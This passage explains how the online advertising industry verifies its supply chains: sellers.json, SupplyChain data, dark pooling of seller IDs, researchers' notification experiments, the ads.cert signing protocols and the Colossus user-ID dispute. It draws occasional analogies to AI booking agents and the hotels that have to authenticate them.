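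Misinformation sites had more errors of every type, but the comparison sites had so many that an error is weak evidence of dishonesty. A seller ID that an exchange doesn't list also may not be "fabricated", because an old line for a closed account would produce the same mismatch.

The researchers also compared the sellers.json files of 344 exchanges that served at least one of the 669 misinformation sites with those of 483 exchanges that served none.

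| Problem in sellers.json entries | Exchanges serving misinformation sites | Other exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Invalid seller type | 0% | 0.7% |
| Invalid domain name | 54.8% | 0.8% |
| Confidential seller | 46.1% | 0.1% |
| Intermediary without its own sellers.json file | 49.8% | 13.3% |
| Seller ID shared by several domains | 95.3% | 62.6% |

Shared IDs are a particular problem because unrelated websites can use them to sell through one account.

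The large gaps in the table may partly reflect the size of a few exchanges. Google's file has more than a million entries, most of them for small publishers and app developers with incomplete data, according to Playwire's *Transparency Benchmarks* (2026). If every entry counts equally, a file that long can largely determine the result for its whole group.

Playwire, which manages advertising for publishers, was reporting figures from Jounce Media, a New York research firm that grades advertising supply chains. Jounce used to count every account equally and gave Google's exchange a transparency score of 14%. When it weighted accounts by the number of offers they sent, the score rose to 78%, which is closer to what a buyer encounters.

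### How failures add up along a chain

A chain matches only if every link does, so if each link matches independently with probability *p*, a chain of *n* links matches with probability *p*ⁿ. IAB Europe's 2025 study matched about 79% of valid ads.txt lines to a sellers.json record. If each link matched at that rate, a three-link chain would match 0.79³ ≈ 49% of the time.

This is an illustration, not an estimate. The 79% counts lines in files, including lines that nobody sells through, and doesn't measure how often buyers see them. Failures also cluster, because a missing file breaks every link that depends on it. IAB Europe's attempts to collect sellers.json files succeeded only about 61% of the time, as PPC Land reports. The result also depends heavily on the starting figure. Jounce found in April 2026 that 97.6% of offers, across 937 exchanges, led to a sellers.json entry with full details.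 At that rate, a three-link chain would match about 93% of the time.

Vickers measured whole chains, using offers that HUMAN screened for its customers in the last week of October 2023:

| | Web | Apps and connected TV | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offers that carried a chain | 94% | 62% | 79% |
| Of those, declared complete | 99% | 97% | 98% |
| Authorized (where the publisher had a file) | 93% | 84% | 90% |
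| Transparent | 92% | 87% | 90% |
| Consistent | 52% | 33% | 44% |
| Valid on all three tests | 49% | 31% | 42% |

About 77% of all offers carried a chain that the sender declared complete, but only about a third carried one that passed every test. Nearly every sender set the completeness flag to 1, so it was almost useless as a signal.

Most failures occurred at the ends of the chain. The links between neighboring nodes held in 90% of chains, but only half of chains had both a first node that matched the site's owner and a last node that matched the account making the offer. Vickers recommends that publishers add the OWNERDOMAIN line and make sure it matches their sellers.json entry, so many of these failures may have come from one missing or outdated line.

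Vickers thought it unlikely that more than half of the offers were fraudulent and concluded that many honest chains were failing. A buyer who rejected every invalid chain would have lost a lot of genuine ad space, but accepting them would have let through fraud as well as honest mistakes. A hotel that checks chains of agents could face the same problem, and will probably stop checking if most honest bookings fail.

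These figures are three years old and come from one company's own customers. Newer public figures cover parts of the problem. Jounce's 97.6%, for example, measures whether an offer leads to a detailed entry, not whether the whole chain is complete. PPC Land still used Vickers's numbers for complete chains in September 2026.

### What buying platforms enforce

Google's Display & Video 360 rejects an offer if any seller in the SupplyChain object is missing from the publisher's ads.txt file. Google also treats an empty object as unauthorized. Google's *Bid transparency with the SupplyChain object* describes a publisher that lists its manager's account at Google but omits the line for its own account with the manager. Google marks this chain as complete, but buyers may still reject the offer.

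This rule corresponds to Vickers's authorization test. In 2023, a platform that enforced only this test would have rejected about 10% of the chains it could check, compared with 58% if it had enforced all three tests. That difference gives platforms a strong reason to enforce only the easiest test and leave the links between companies unchecked.

Sellers face some pressure to fill in the records. Equativ warns that many buyers enforce the standards and that sellers who ignore them can lose revenue. IAB UK requires an up-to-date sellers.json file for certification.

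Some buying platforms have gone further and stopped buying resold space. By May 2026 The Trade Desk, one of the largest, was blocking nearly all "rebroadcasting", according to Playwire's *Supply Path Transparency Is Coming. Here's What Publishers Need to Know* (2026). Rebroadcasting is Jounce's term for resale by a company that doesn't have exclusive rights to the space. Besides fraud, buyers had reason to avoid it because each reseller takes a fee and may offer the same space again. In Jounce's April figures, buyers spent half as much per offer on rebroadcast space as on space they could buy most directly.

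Banning resellers is easier than checking every link in the chain, but it also excludes honest resellers. AdExchanger's *Resellers Crackdowns Are A Good Thing, Right* reports that small streaming channels often depend on resellers because the large TV services they appear on control much of their ad space. Revry, an LGBTQ+ streaming network, said The Trade Desk blocked its ad exchange even though advertisers had asked to buy there. The Trade Desk had also changed its policy in August 2025 to count all selling platforms as resellers. A critic quoted by Digiday accused it of redefining an industry-wide term to influence where buyers spent their money.

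The seller types cause a similar dispute. An ad manager may be the only practical source of ad space on a small site, but sellers.json lists it as an INTERMEDIARY because it doesn't own the site. AdExchanger's *Seller.json is great but it could be better* argues that buyers who avoid intermediaries cut off these managers and the sites that depend on them.

Resale remains common despite the bans. Jounce's June 2026 report found that rebroadcasting accounted for 44% of display auctions and 26% of video auctions, according to PPC Land's *Gaming desktop apps take 11% of web bid requests* (2026). The average publisher had authorized 19.5 of its 29.2 direct selling partners to resell its space. Unauthorized resellers also sent more than 99% of the ad offers for MTN TV, a streaming service for Apple TV that grew from almost nothing in late 2025 into one of the 30 largest sources of TV ad offers.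 A buyer who checked the list of authorized sellers could have rejected those resellers' offers.

Buyers who want to avoid resale can't rely on the labels. In April, 15% of the offers that Jounce classed as rebroadcasting came from sellers that publishers' files wrongly listed as DIRECT. Of all offers, 15% came from accounts with the type BOTH, which doesn't show whether a particular offer is direct. These error rates depend on Jounce's judgment of who is a reseller, and *Explaining Jounce Media* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Jounce's labels are disputed. Playwire also has an interest in the results, because Jounce includes it among 100 trusted sellers.

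### Companies that handle an offer without taking payment

Version 1.0 of the SupplyChain object records only the companies in the payment chain. Other companies may create the offer, change it or choose where to send it without being listed. MarTech's *Advertisers may finally see who really touches their bid requests* (2026) gives ad servers and the systems that insert ads into video streams as examples.

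Some former resellers now use this gap to keep their business by offering publishers "managed wrappers", auction systems that they run on the publisher's behalf. The exchange used to pay the reseller, which then paid the publisher. With a managed wrapper, the exchange pays the publisher and the wrapper company separately, so the sale looks direct even though the company does the same technical work as before. A publisher with six wrappers can send out the same ad space six times without a reseller appearing in any of the chains. Jounce considers this a deliberate attempt to reach buyers who are trying to avoid resale.

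For agents, a list based on payment would leave out even more intermediaries. Ana's assistant may earn nothing from her hotel booking, but it writes down her 600-euro limit and passes it on.

In 2026 IAB Tech Lab proposed version 1.1 of the SupplyChain object, which would add companies that take control of an offer but are not in the payment chain. Their nodes would have `hp` set to 0, a value the original standard had reserved for this purpose. TV Technology's *IAB Tech Lab Releases SupplyChain v1.1* (2026) reports that the public could comment until August 21 and that chains would often become longer. Rob Hazan of The Trade Desk supported the change, arguing that buyers are better off with a long chain that names everyone than a short one that hides something. *IAB Tech Lab sets rules to curb duplicate ad bid requests industry-wide* (Rijo, 2026) reports that a separate set of voluntary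 guidelines in September also addressed gaps in the chain.

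## Shared accounts that hide the true source

A chain that names every company in a sale can still hide the website where the advertisement will appear. The seller ID at the start of the chain identifies an account, and several websites can sell through the same account. The industry calls this *pooling*. When the websites are unrelated, it is called *dark pooling*, because a buyer can't tell from the ID which one is supplying the ad space.

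### How an unvetted site passes the checks

*The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* explains the problem with three invented websites:

1. The owner of sportsnews.example applies for an account at an exchange. The exchange reviews the site, approves it and issues a seller ID, say 4471.
2. The owner also runs nbanews.example and uses the same ID there. Both sites list the account as DIRECT in their ads.txt files, as the exchange expects.
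3. The owner then lets fakesportsnews.example use the ID in return for a share of its advertising income. The exchange would have rejected this low-quality site if it had applied for its own account. The site copies the same line into its ads.txt file.

The public files now contain these entries:

```
exchange.example, 4471, DIRECT        (ads.txt, on all three sites)
4471: sportsnews.example, PUBLISHER   (sellers.json, at the exchange)
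```

A buying platform that receives an offer for ad space on fakesportsnews.example finds the exchange and the seller ID in the site's ads.txt file. The exchange's sellers.json file also lists that ID as a publisher's account. Both checks succeed, so the buyer has reason to think the exchange reviewed the site.

The only warning sign is that the account belongs to sportsnews.example and the offer is for a different site, but legitimate offers from nbanews.example have the same mismatch.

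The low-quality site needs the account owner's cooperation because the exchange pays whoever holds the account. But two sites can share a pool without knowing about each other. A selling platform may use one exchange account for all its client sites. If it accepts a bad site, that site gets the same seller ID as the good ones. Offers the bad site makes under a good client's name will then pass the ads.txt check, as in the 404bot scheme.

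### Why exchanges can't simply ban shared IDs

MediaPost's *IAB Tech Lab Updates Ads.txt To Help Buyers Determine Owner, Manager* (2022) describes a real shared account with an innocent explanation. Hearst owns the websites of the Connecticut Post and the Houston Chronicle, and both sites list the same account at the exchange OpenX as DIRECT. OpenX's sellers.json file gives the account's domain as hearst.com, which matches neither newspaper's domain. According to Google's *Provide seller information with sellers.json*, a company with several sites should likewise have one ID for all of them.

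IAB Tech Lab's *Ads.txt 1.1 Implementation Guide* (2022) covers the OWNERDOMAIN line, which addresses this problem. If both newspapers name hearst.com as their owner, a buyer can see why they share an account. But each site writes its own line, so fakesportsnews.example could name sportsnews.example as its owner and pass the comparison.

A stronger check would need confirmation from someone other than the site. *The Devil is in the Details* (Papadogiannakis, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2023) proposes that exchanges publish the full list of websites allowed to use each DIRECT seller ID and limit how many websites can share one. A buyer could then look up fakesportsnews.example in a list that neither the site nor the account's owner controls. The exchange would have to review every site an owner wanted to add.

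Small publishers that sell through a manager's account are another reason not to ban pooling. A rule of one ID per site would shut them out or force each exchange to handle a huge number of tiny accounts.

### How many pools mix unrelated sites

*The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* collected ads.txt files from the 100,000 most popular websites in February 2022 and found that about 20,000 had one. The files contained 79,000 pools, which are combinations of an exchange and a seller ID that more than one site listed. The largest pool had nearly 9,000 sites. The paper used a list of companies and their domains from the search company DuckDuckGo to find out who owned the sites.

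| | Pools with a misinformation site | Other pools |
|---|---|---|
| Number of pools | 8,700 | 70,500 |
| Average number of sites | 412 | 20 |
| More than one owner | 85% | 41% |
| One owner, confirmed or likely | 9.5% | 36.2% |
| Owners unknown | 5.6% | 22.7% |

The counts behind the first column of percentages add up to about 10,100 pools, not 8,700, so the 85% may be slightly off. A bigger problem is that pools in the two groups differ so much in size. A pool of 400 sites is more likely than a pool of 20 to include a misinformation site, and more likely to include two owners. The researchers didn't compare pools of similar size, so the table can't show how much of the gap comes from operators of misinformation sites seeking out mixed pools.

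Even among pools with no known misinformation site, at least 41% mixed different owners, so a buyer who treated every mixed pool as fraud would reject a large part of the ordinary market.

Anyone can copy a line from another site's file, so a shared line doesn't prove that both sites sell through the account. The researchers therefore loaded 669 misinformation sites twice in an automated browser and searched the advertising traffic for other companies' seller IDs. On galactic-connection.com, for example, they found an ID that Google's sellers.json file lists under volcanodiscovery.com, an unrelated site.

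They confirmed 297 pools in use across 38 exchanges. Of these, 203 mixed unrelated owners and 15 had a single owner. The researchers couldn't classify the other 79. Google had issued the IDs for 120 of the pools and PubMatic for 48. The largest mixed pool included 47 misinformation sites, and its ID didn't appear in PubMatic's sellers.json file. The true number of pools is probably higher, because the traffic visible in a browser is mostly that of winning bidders and because some companies disguise the IDs.

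Papadogiannakis and colleagues searched much more of the web, visiting about 7 million websites in early 2023 and finding ads.txt files on 456,971. They counted only seller IDs that sites listed as DIRECT, since a reseller's account is supposed to serve many sites. Even so, they found 185,535 pools. Half had four sites or fewer, which is consistent with a publisher owning a few sites. The median pool size was 336.5 sites for pools that included a misinformation site and 645 for those that included a piracy site.

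Some of the DIRECT labels were clearly wrong. One ID appeared as DIRECT on 42,412 websites, including WikiHow and IGN, although the exchange that issued it, Conversant, lists it as belonging to an intermediary called 33Across. It is unlikely that so many site owners made the same mistake independently. The researchers think resellers give their clients the lines to paste in, already labeled DIRECT.

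To find pools with different owners, the researchers looked up who had registered each domain. Because privacy services hide most of these records, the researchers learned the owners of only 3,981 sites, less than 1% of those with a file. They still found almost 15,000 pools with more than one owner. They consider this a minimum, and it probably is, because so many owners are unknown. But they compared owners by name, so two subsidiaries of one company could count as unrelated.

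They also write that the earlier study underestimated dark pooling by a factor of 15. This figure refers to the average size of pools with a misinformation site, which was 15 times larger in the full sample than among the 100,000 most popular sites. It doesn't measure the number of dark pools or their revenue.

The same study found 33 ad companies that some exchanges listed as intermediaries and others as publishers. Seven months later there were 37. One of them, Kiosked, appeared as a publisher at 67 other ad companies, and almost 1,500 websites listed as DIRECT an ID that Yahoo had issued to it. A buyer who tries to avoid resellers by choosing accounts with the type PUBLISHER would still buy from such a company.

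Nobody outside the exchanges can see how much money goes through shared accounts. Papadogiannakis and colleagues used Google's revenue calculator to estimate that 146 websites that sold through these mislabeled intermediaries earned a combined $5.3 million a year, or about $36,000 per site. The calculator uses a site's traffic, subject and audience location, so the figure is a rough guess at the sites' total advertising income, of which an unknown share came through the intermediaries.

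### Ads from well-known brands

To see who was paying, *The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* examined 4,246 ads from 2,068 brands, collected over ten visits to each of the 669 misinformation sites. It used a crude test of reputation, counting a brand as reputable if its own website was among the thousand most popular. Fifty-five brands passed, including Microsoft, Nike and Harvard.

More than half of the misinformation sites in at least one dark pool had ads from a reputable brand, compared with less than a third of the others, a gap of nearly 20 percentage points. The researchers write that dark pooling "significantly increases" the chance of such ads, but they measured only a correlation. A misinformation site with many visitors has more ad space to sell, and may both join more pools and attract more brands.

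The researchers wrote to all 55 brands and received 11 replies. Eight brands said they hadn't known about the ads and hadn't meant to place them. Four were using a brand safety service, which is supposed to keep ads off unsuitable sites. One brand searched its buying platform's logs for the misinformation site, didn't find it, and suspected dark pooling. If the offer of ad space named a different site, blocking the misinformation site's domain couldn't have helped.

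An advertiser can block a seller ID instead, but then it loses every honest site in the pool. It also has to know which sites use the ID, and no exchange publishes that.

### Google's program for managed sites

Exchanges themselves offer programs that lead to pooling. In Google's Multiple Customer Management, a "parent" company manages advertising for "child" publishers. Google's *About Multiple Customer Management* describes an option in which the child site uses the parent's ad code with an added identifier. The identifier lets Google tell the child sites apart, but buyers see the parent's seller ID for all of them. Google pays the parent, and the sales appear in the parent's reports.

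The researchers linked 15 of the 203 mixed pools to parents in this program. Those parents served 27 misinformation sites. The real number may be higher, because Google had marked most of the accounts as confidential. Google prohibits ads on sites that make unreliable claims, but its public documents didn't make clear whether Google or the parent had to check the sites.

Google's current help pages describe checks at both levels. Each child publisher needs its own account so that Google can identify and vet it, according to *About Manage Inventory*. Google also reviews each site before it can show ads and may act against a whole account after repeated violations, according to *Add child publisher sites to Ad Manager*. Google can reject a site under one parent and later approve it under another, for example because its content has changed. The study's data are from 2022, so they can't show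 how well these rules work today.

The results varied widely with the company that held the shared account:

| Holder of the seller IDs | Pools | Pools with a misinformation site |
|---|---|---|
| Google | 5,100 | 598 (12%) |
| Gannett | 370 | 5 (1%) |
| GumGum (justpremium.com) | 337 | 84 (25%) |
| TownNews | 313 | 0 |
| Hearst | 219 | 1 (less than 1%) |

Gannett and Hearst are newspaper companies that own many sites. TownNews is more comparable to GumGum because it manages advertising for other companies, mainly local media. Its record shows that a manager can run hundreds of pools without letting in known misinformation sites, although local newspapers are easier to vet than websites in general.

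Exchanges had little financial reason to be strict. They take a share of each sale, so they lose income when they remove a site, while the damage to a brand's reputation falls on the advertiser. Of 470 exchanges that listed at least one misinformation site as a publisher in October 2021, only 39 had removed any by February 2022. Revcontent had the largest reduction, from 204 such sites to 73, but it dropped about 87% of all its publishers in that period, so misinformation may not have been the reason.

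### What happened when researchers told the companies

*Towards Multi-Stakeholder Vulnerability Notifications in the Ad-Tech Supply Chain* describes a later nine-month experiment in which the same research group tested whether companies would break up dark pools if someone pointed them out. The group started with about 1,000 problem websites, including phishing, piracy and misinformation sites, and identified the companies that shared pools with them or bought ads on them.

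The researchers contacted these companies in three rounds. The first covered 1,700 popular publishers whose seller IDs appeared in the problem sites' files, the second 644 ad networks (exchanges and selling platforms), and the third 635 advertisers. The rounds were several weeks apart so the researchers could tell which group had caused a change. In each round, they randomly assigned a third of the companies to get an email from academics and a third to get one that also carried the branding of Check My Ads, an activist group. They did not contact the remaining third until the study ended.

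Four to five weeks after each round, the researchers counted the dark pools again and compared each recipient with a similar company that had received no email. They considered a recipient to have taken remedial action if its number of dark pools fell relative to that company's.

| Recipient | What the researchers counted | Share that improved | Average change, all recipients | Average change, improved only |
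|---|---|---|---|---|
| Publishers | Problem sites using the publisher's IDs | 54.0% | +2.9 | −30.2 |
| Ad networks | Dark pools using IDs the network issued | 81.6% | −0.7 | −1.5 |
| Ad networks | Dark pools using IDs the network got from others | 76.9% | +3.2 | −1.4 |
| Advertisers | Dark pools at the networks that served their ads | 72.6% | +0.7 | −0.7 |

The researchers conclude that notifications are effective, especially when they go to ad networks. However, the percentages rely on a weak standard for "improved." A network with two more dark pools than before would count as improved if its counterpart had gained five. Among publishers, 54% improved, which is close to the half that chance alone might produce. For the average across all publishers to be +2.9, the other 46% must have done worse than their counterparts by about 42 problem sites each.

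Ad networks have the best results, which makes sense because they issue the IDs and can reassign them. The emails may well have led many of them to make small corrections. But in three of the four rows the average recipient did slightly worse than its counterpart, so the experiment doesn't show that dark pooling fell overall.

The replies help explain why publishers achieved so little. One admitted, "I've always just included whatever lines that [AdX] tell us to add," where "AdX" stands for an exchange. Others cleaned up their own files but could not remove their IDs from another site's file. One ad network insisted that the report was wrong and all the sites on its list were legitimate, but within hours it had added a note to its sellers.json file saying it no longer worked with the misinformation publisher.

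### One credential for many customers' agents

When Ana's booking agent uses one credential for all its customers, the hotel is in the ad buyer's position. The hotel checked the company behind the agent before signing a contract, much as the exchange checked sportsnews.example, but it has never checked the company's customers.

If one customer makes fifty bookings with stolen cards, the hotel can't use the shared credential to tell those bookings from Ana's. Blocking the credential would also shut out Ana and every other honest customer, just as blocking a pooled seller ID shuts out honest websites. Banning shared credentials would be hard too, since few hotels want a separate contract with every traveler.

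The company could add a customer number to each booking, like the child identifier in Google's ad code. The hotel could then block one customer and keep the rest. But the company would assign the numbers itself, so a dishonest company could give the same fraudster a new number every day.

*The Inventory is Dark and Full of Misinformation* describes dark pooling through partner programs as a breakdown of "trust delegation". Exchanges let their partners hand out access to seller IDs without properly making the partners responsible for vetting the sites that used those IDs. The paper points to web security certificates and app stores, where companies also delegate vetting, and argues that this works only if someone monitors the delegates and can revoke their rights. The hotel would therefore have to require the booking company to vet its customers, inspect how it does so, and be willing to cancel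 the credential even if the company brings in a lot of business.

Theft is more dangerous with agents than with advertising accounts. Copying a seller ID brings in no money by itself, but someone who steals the booking company's credential may be able to make reservations immediately, and the hotel would attribute them to a partner it trusts.

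## Signing the messages: ads.cert

A buyer can check all of these public files and still not know whether the publisher made a particular offer or whether someone changed it on the way. Neal Richter co-chaired the working group for OpenRTB, the protocol that exchanges and buying platforms use to send offers and bids. In AdExchanger's *Will Ads.cert Be The IAB's Next Big Inventory Clean-Up Play?*, he said ads.txt solved authorization but not authentication, because there was "no way to sign inventory so that it can't be changed."

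IAB Tech Lab has used the name ads.cert for two different attempts to fix this. In the 2018 design, the publisher signs the offer. In the 2021 design, each company proves its identity to the next one.

### The publisher's signature

The first design copied a system for email called DKIM, in which the sender's domain signs a message and any later mail server can check the signature. The beta specification, IAB Tech Lab's *Ads.cert v1.0* (2018), adapts it for advertising:

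1. The publisher creates a private key and posts the matching public key on its own website, for example at news.example/ads-cert.1.txt.
2. When a visitor opens a page, the publisher's ad server takes a few fields of the offer, puts them in alphabetical order and signs the resulting text.
3. The ad server adds the signature to the offer, along with the name of the key file and a list of the signed fields.
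4. A buyer rebuilds the text from the offer it received and checks the signature with the publisher's public key.

The signed text for a display ad might be:

```
domain=news.example&ft=d&tid=ABC7E92FBD6A
```

The `ft` field gives the format, here display, and `tid` is a transaction ID unique to this opportunity to show an ad. If a reseller changes the format to video to get a higher price, the buyer's text no longer matches the signature, and the reseller can't make a new signature.

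A publisher could also sign fields such as the visitor's internet address, the device's advertising ID and the visitor's privacy choices. If buyers had insisted on signatures, Methbot could not have invented offers from The New York Times. But dark pooling would have continued, because the seller ID isn't signed and a low-quality site that uses another site's account can truthfully sign for its own domain.

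The specification also describes attacks that would still work. An exchange could copy a genuine offer and show the winning ad on a cheaper site. Buyers could look for repeated transaction IDs, but publishers often offer the same space along several routes, so only repeats from the same exchange are suspicious. A fraudster could also load the publisher's page inside another website, which would make the publisher's server sign offers for false visits. A bot that visited the real site would also get a valid signature.

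According to an early Digiday article, everyone in the chain would be able to sign. But the 2018 draft allowed only one signature, at the start, and left signatures by exchanges for a later version. A buyer could therefore have detected a change but not identified which intermediary made it.

### The move to OpenRTB 3.0

The signature needed four new fields, which IAB Tech Lab added to OpenRTB 3.0, a redesign of the whole protocol. Most of the market was still using version 2.5, and 3.0 wasn't backward compatible, so companies had to upgrade their bidding systems before they could use ads.cert.

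IAB Tech Lab expected full adoption of OpenRTB 3.0 in early 2019. Ziaei, in *Ads.cert*, a column from the third quarter of 2020, described signing as still "sidelined". He argued that companies would have to adopt it together, with the largest committing first. Companies couldn't justify the expense because they couldn't measure how much fraud signing would prevent without the signed data.

IAB Tech Lab then started again. IAB Tech Lab's *Ads.Cert*, the standard's web page, calls version 2.0 a "complete departure" from the 2018 design.

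### Authenticated Connections

The second version was originally meant to identify companies that insert ads into streaming television, Shailley Singh of IAB Tech Lab said in MediaPost's *IAB Tech Lab's Shailley Singh Talks About CTV Ad Fraud, Transparency*. Many streaming services use *server-side ad insertion*, in which a company's server puts the ads into the video before it reaches the viewer. Ad requests and billing notices then come from a data center instead of the viewer's television. Fraudsters can rent servers from the same cloud providers, pretend to be an ad insertion company and charge for ads that nobody saw.

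IAB Tech Lab announced four protocols in September 2021 and released two of them, according to Digital TV News' *IAB Tech Lab announces ads.cert 2.0 authentication protocols* (2021). In Call Signs, a company identifies itself by a domain name. Authenticated Connections uses that domain to authenticate messages between servers. IAB Tech Lab's *ads.cert Authenticated Connections Protocol Specification* (2022) gives the details. Suppose an ad insertion company, adserver.example, sends a billing notice to buyer.example:

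1. The ad server has a private key *a* and the buyer has a private key *b*. They compute the public keys *A* = X25519(*a*, 9) and *B* = X25519(*b*, 9). X25519 is a standard function that is easy to compute but impractical to reverse.
2. Each company publishes its public key in the domain name system, the internet's directory of domain names.
3. The ad server looks up *B* and computes *K* = X25519(*a*, *B*). The buyer looks up *A* and computes X25519(*b*, *A*), which gives the same *K*. The two companies now share a secret without having sent it to each other.
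4. The ad server writes a short message with both companies' domains, the time and a random number. It uses *K* to compute two HMAC codes, one covering the message and the contents of the request, and the other also covering the web address it is calling.
5. The ad server attaches the message and the codes to the request. The buyer repeats the calculation and compares the results.

In the formulas below, `+` means joining pieces of data end to end:

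```
sigb = HMAC(K, message + hash(body))
sigu = HMAC(K, message + hash(body) + hash(URL))
```

A match shows that the request came from a company with the private key for adserver.example and that nobody changed it between the two servers. It doesn't prove that the company is honest. According to IAB Tech Lab's *ads.cert Primer* (2022), anyone can register a domain, publish a key and take part within minutes. Buyers and certification bodies still have to decide which domains to trust.

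### A chain of three companies

Suppose news.example offers space for a display ad to buyer.example through reseller.example, and the reseller changes the format to video:

```
news.example     -> reseller.example   format=display   code made with K1
reseller.example -> buyer.example      format=video     code made with K2
```

The news site and the reseller share the secret K1, and the reseller and the buyer share K2. The reseller checks the first code, changes the format and computes a new code with K2. The buyer's check succeeds because the second message came from the reseller.

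It wouldn't help if the reseller also forwarded the news site's original message and code. The buyer doesn't know K1, so it can't distinguish the code from a random number. Even if the reseller revealed K1, the buyer couldn't rely on the code, because the reseller could have written the message itself and used K1 to compute the code.

IAB Tech Lab chose this property deliberately. Its primer explains that outsiders could check a public-key signature, whereas the sender of an HMAC code can plausibly deny having sent the message. *Authentic Connections* (Lopez and Sell, 2023), a post for the security company HUMAN, lists among the design principles that nobody should be able to use ads.cert to prove that something happened. This protects business privacy, but it also means the codes can't settle a dispute over who changed an offer.

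The design suits billing notices because the ad insertion company can contact the buyer directly. IAB Tech Lab planned a third protocol, Authenticated Delivery, for offers that pass through intermediaries. It would let buyers detect changes made since the offer left its source. According to the January 2022 primer, the protocol was expected to follow soon, but the standard's web page still listed it as a future project in February 2024.

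If the hotel in Lisbon used codes like these, it could confirm that the booking agent had asked for a room at 900 euros, but not that Ana's phone had set a limit of 600.

### The Colossus dispute

In May 2024 the research firm Adalytics reported a mismatch in the user IDs that buyers received through Colossus, a selling platform. Advertisers use these IDs to recognize people and may bid more for someone they believe to be a doctor, for example, so a wrong ID can lead them to pay a high price for the wrong audience.

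Adalytics' *Are user IDs declared consistently in ad auctions?* looked at ads bought through The Trade Desk. Each ad's code included the user ID that The Trade Desk appeared to have received in the offer. Adalytics compared this ID with the one The Trade Desk had stored in the visitor's Chrome browser. The two always matched in the sampled ads from 15 of 16 selling platforms and other sources. In most of the sampled ads from Colossus, they didn't match, and during one visit to blavity.com the ads' code contained two different wrong IDs for the same person.

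Adalytics made no claim about intent. It used a convenience sample, so it couldn't estimate how common the mismatches were. It also couldn't see whether anyone had later refunded the advertisers.

Colossus denied responsibility and sued Adalytics for defamation. Colossus SSP (2024) said it could not alter the IDs because an intermediary governed how the transactions worked. According to AdExchanger's *Adalytics Claims Colossus SSP Is Misdeclaring IDs In Its Bid Requests*, Colossus's chief executive named the intermediary as BidSwitch, which connects selling platforms to buying platforms. BidSwitch's owner, Criteo, replied that BidSwitch passes offers through unchanged. The Trade Desk said it had known about problems with Colossus for more than a year and bought from it only when an advertiser specifically asked.

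The dispute is hard to settle because companies in the chain have to translate user IDs. Digiday's *Making sense of the allegations and defenses* explains that BidSwitch matches its own ID for a visitor to the ID that The Trade Desk uses. If Colossus sent BidSwitch the wrong BidSwitch ID, theресulting Trade Desk ID could therefore be wrong even if Colossus never handled it. Colossus's parent company said Digiday had misread the documentation.

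Augustine Fou, the ad fraud researcher, told Digiday that neither company had deliberately falsified the IDs. In AdMonsters' *Is the Colossus SSP Pile On Deserved?*, he added that all selling platforms have mismatches. That doesn't explain why Colossus had so many more than others. Digiday reviewed test results from an unnamed advertising executive, who found occasional mismatches at most exchanges but never a match at Colossus. TrustX, another selling platform in the Adalytics sample, also used BidSwitch but had no mismatches. This makes a general fault at BidSwitch less likely, but doesn't rule out a problem in its connection with Colossus.

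With Authenticated Connections, BidSwitch could have verified that an offer came from Colossus, but it couldn't have used the code to prove to anyone else what Colossus had sent. An ordinary digital signature from Colossus on each offer would have provided that proof. The publisher's signature from the 2018 design wouldn't have helped, because it didn't cover the buyer's ID for a visitor.

The parent company's 2024 annual report still listed legal proceedings over the article as ongoing, according to Quartz. In September 2026 BidSwitch announced that selling platforms could have Adalytics analyze their offers for free. Rijo (2026), in *BidSwitch opens Adalytics bidstream audits to supply partners at no cost*, points out that BidSwitch will review the findings before its partners receive them, and that such research usually finds problems only after payments have been made.

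### Slow adoption

When IAB Tech Lab announced version 2.0, it urged ad insertion companies to adopt Authenticated Connections immediately and buyers of streaming ads to require it. The Media Rating Council, an industry body that sets measurement standards, also called for companies to adopt ads.cert, according to AdExchanger's *IAB Tech Lab Rolling Out Two New Measurement Tools For CTV*. In January 2023, Lopez and Sell wrote that adoption "has been slow". There seem to be no public figures for the share of requests companies authenticate this way.

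Ads.txt spread much faster. IAB's *Guidance for In-App Use of Crucial Ad Fraud Protection Spec Released* reported that more than 2 million domains had adopted it while the first version of ads.cert was still unreleased.

One possible reason for the difference is the computation needed to create and check a code for every offer. According to the primer, public-key signatures take more computation than HMAC, which is one reason IAB Tech Lab chose HMAC for version 2.0. But adoption was slow even with HMAC, so computation is unlikely to be the main reason.

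A bigger obstacle was that both sides had to take part. A publisher could post an ads.txt file on its own, and any buyer could start checking it. The first version of ads.cert required companies along the chain to change protocols. Version 2.0 works with existing systems, but a sender can't compute the shared secret until the recipient has published a key. Public-key signatures would have avoided this, since the sender doesn't need the recipient's key to sign.

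Partial adoption also makes the checks less useful. If most honest companies don't sign, a buyer can't reject unsigned offers, so a fraudster can leave out the signature. The fourth planned protocol, in which devices would authenticate themselves, faced the same problem. Its outline, *Authenticated Devices Proposed Outline Scope Timeline* (2022), predicted that some devices would never support the protocol, so buyers would have to handle "unsupported" traffic separately from invalid traffic. Ads.txt had the same weakness until Google's buying platform began excluding sites without a file by default.

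Signing the whole offer is also impractical because intermediaries have good reasons to change parts of it. They add themselves to the SupplyChain object, translate user IDs and may shorten internet addresses to protect privacy. The 2018 design avoided some of these conflicts by signing only a few fields, and it required the signer to shorten an address before signing or leave it out. Ana's assistant would also have to choose what to sign. It could sign her price limit and dates, but the travel agent would still need to fill in the hotel and room.

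Finally, companies may not want buyers to see more. Signing costs the seller money, while the buyer gets much of the benefit. Jay Friedman, chief executive of the agency Goodway Group, told AdExchanger during the Colossus dispute that advertising technology companies rarely face consequences from one another. There is little direct evidence that anyone resisted ads.cert to hide misconduct, but a dispute over transaction IDs in August 2025 shows how buyers' and sellers' interests can differ. Digiday's *Ad tech briefing one last row before back to school* describes how buyers use these IDs to recognize when several offers are for the same ad space, while some sellers worried about sharing them widely. The 2018 signature relied on the same IDs to prevent reuse.

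The first version probably failed largely because it required a switch to OpenRTB 3.0, but the second version didn't have that requirement and still spread slowly. Both versions made extra work for companies, and those that didn't sign seem to have lost few sales. Ads.txt was easier to adopt and had a large buyer enforcing it, so its success doesn't show which advantage mattered more.

IAB Tech Lab has since returned to public-key signatures in Trusted Server, software that lets publishers run advertising functions on their own servers instead of in visitors' browsers. It released the software in March 2025, according to IAB UK's *IAB Tech Lab launches Trusted Server for publishers* (2025). *Request Signing*, part of the software's documentation, describes signatures that anyone can check with the server's published key. In its example, the signature covers the entire request, so any change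 by an intermediary invalidates the signature. Critics quoted by Digiday objected that selling platforms, not publishers, run most server-side auction systems. A selling platform that ran the server would also control the signing key, and its signature would show only what the platform had sent.

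## Registries and authorization files for agents

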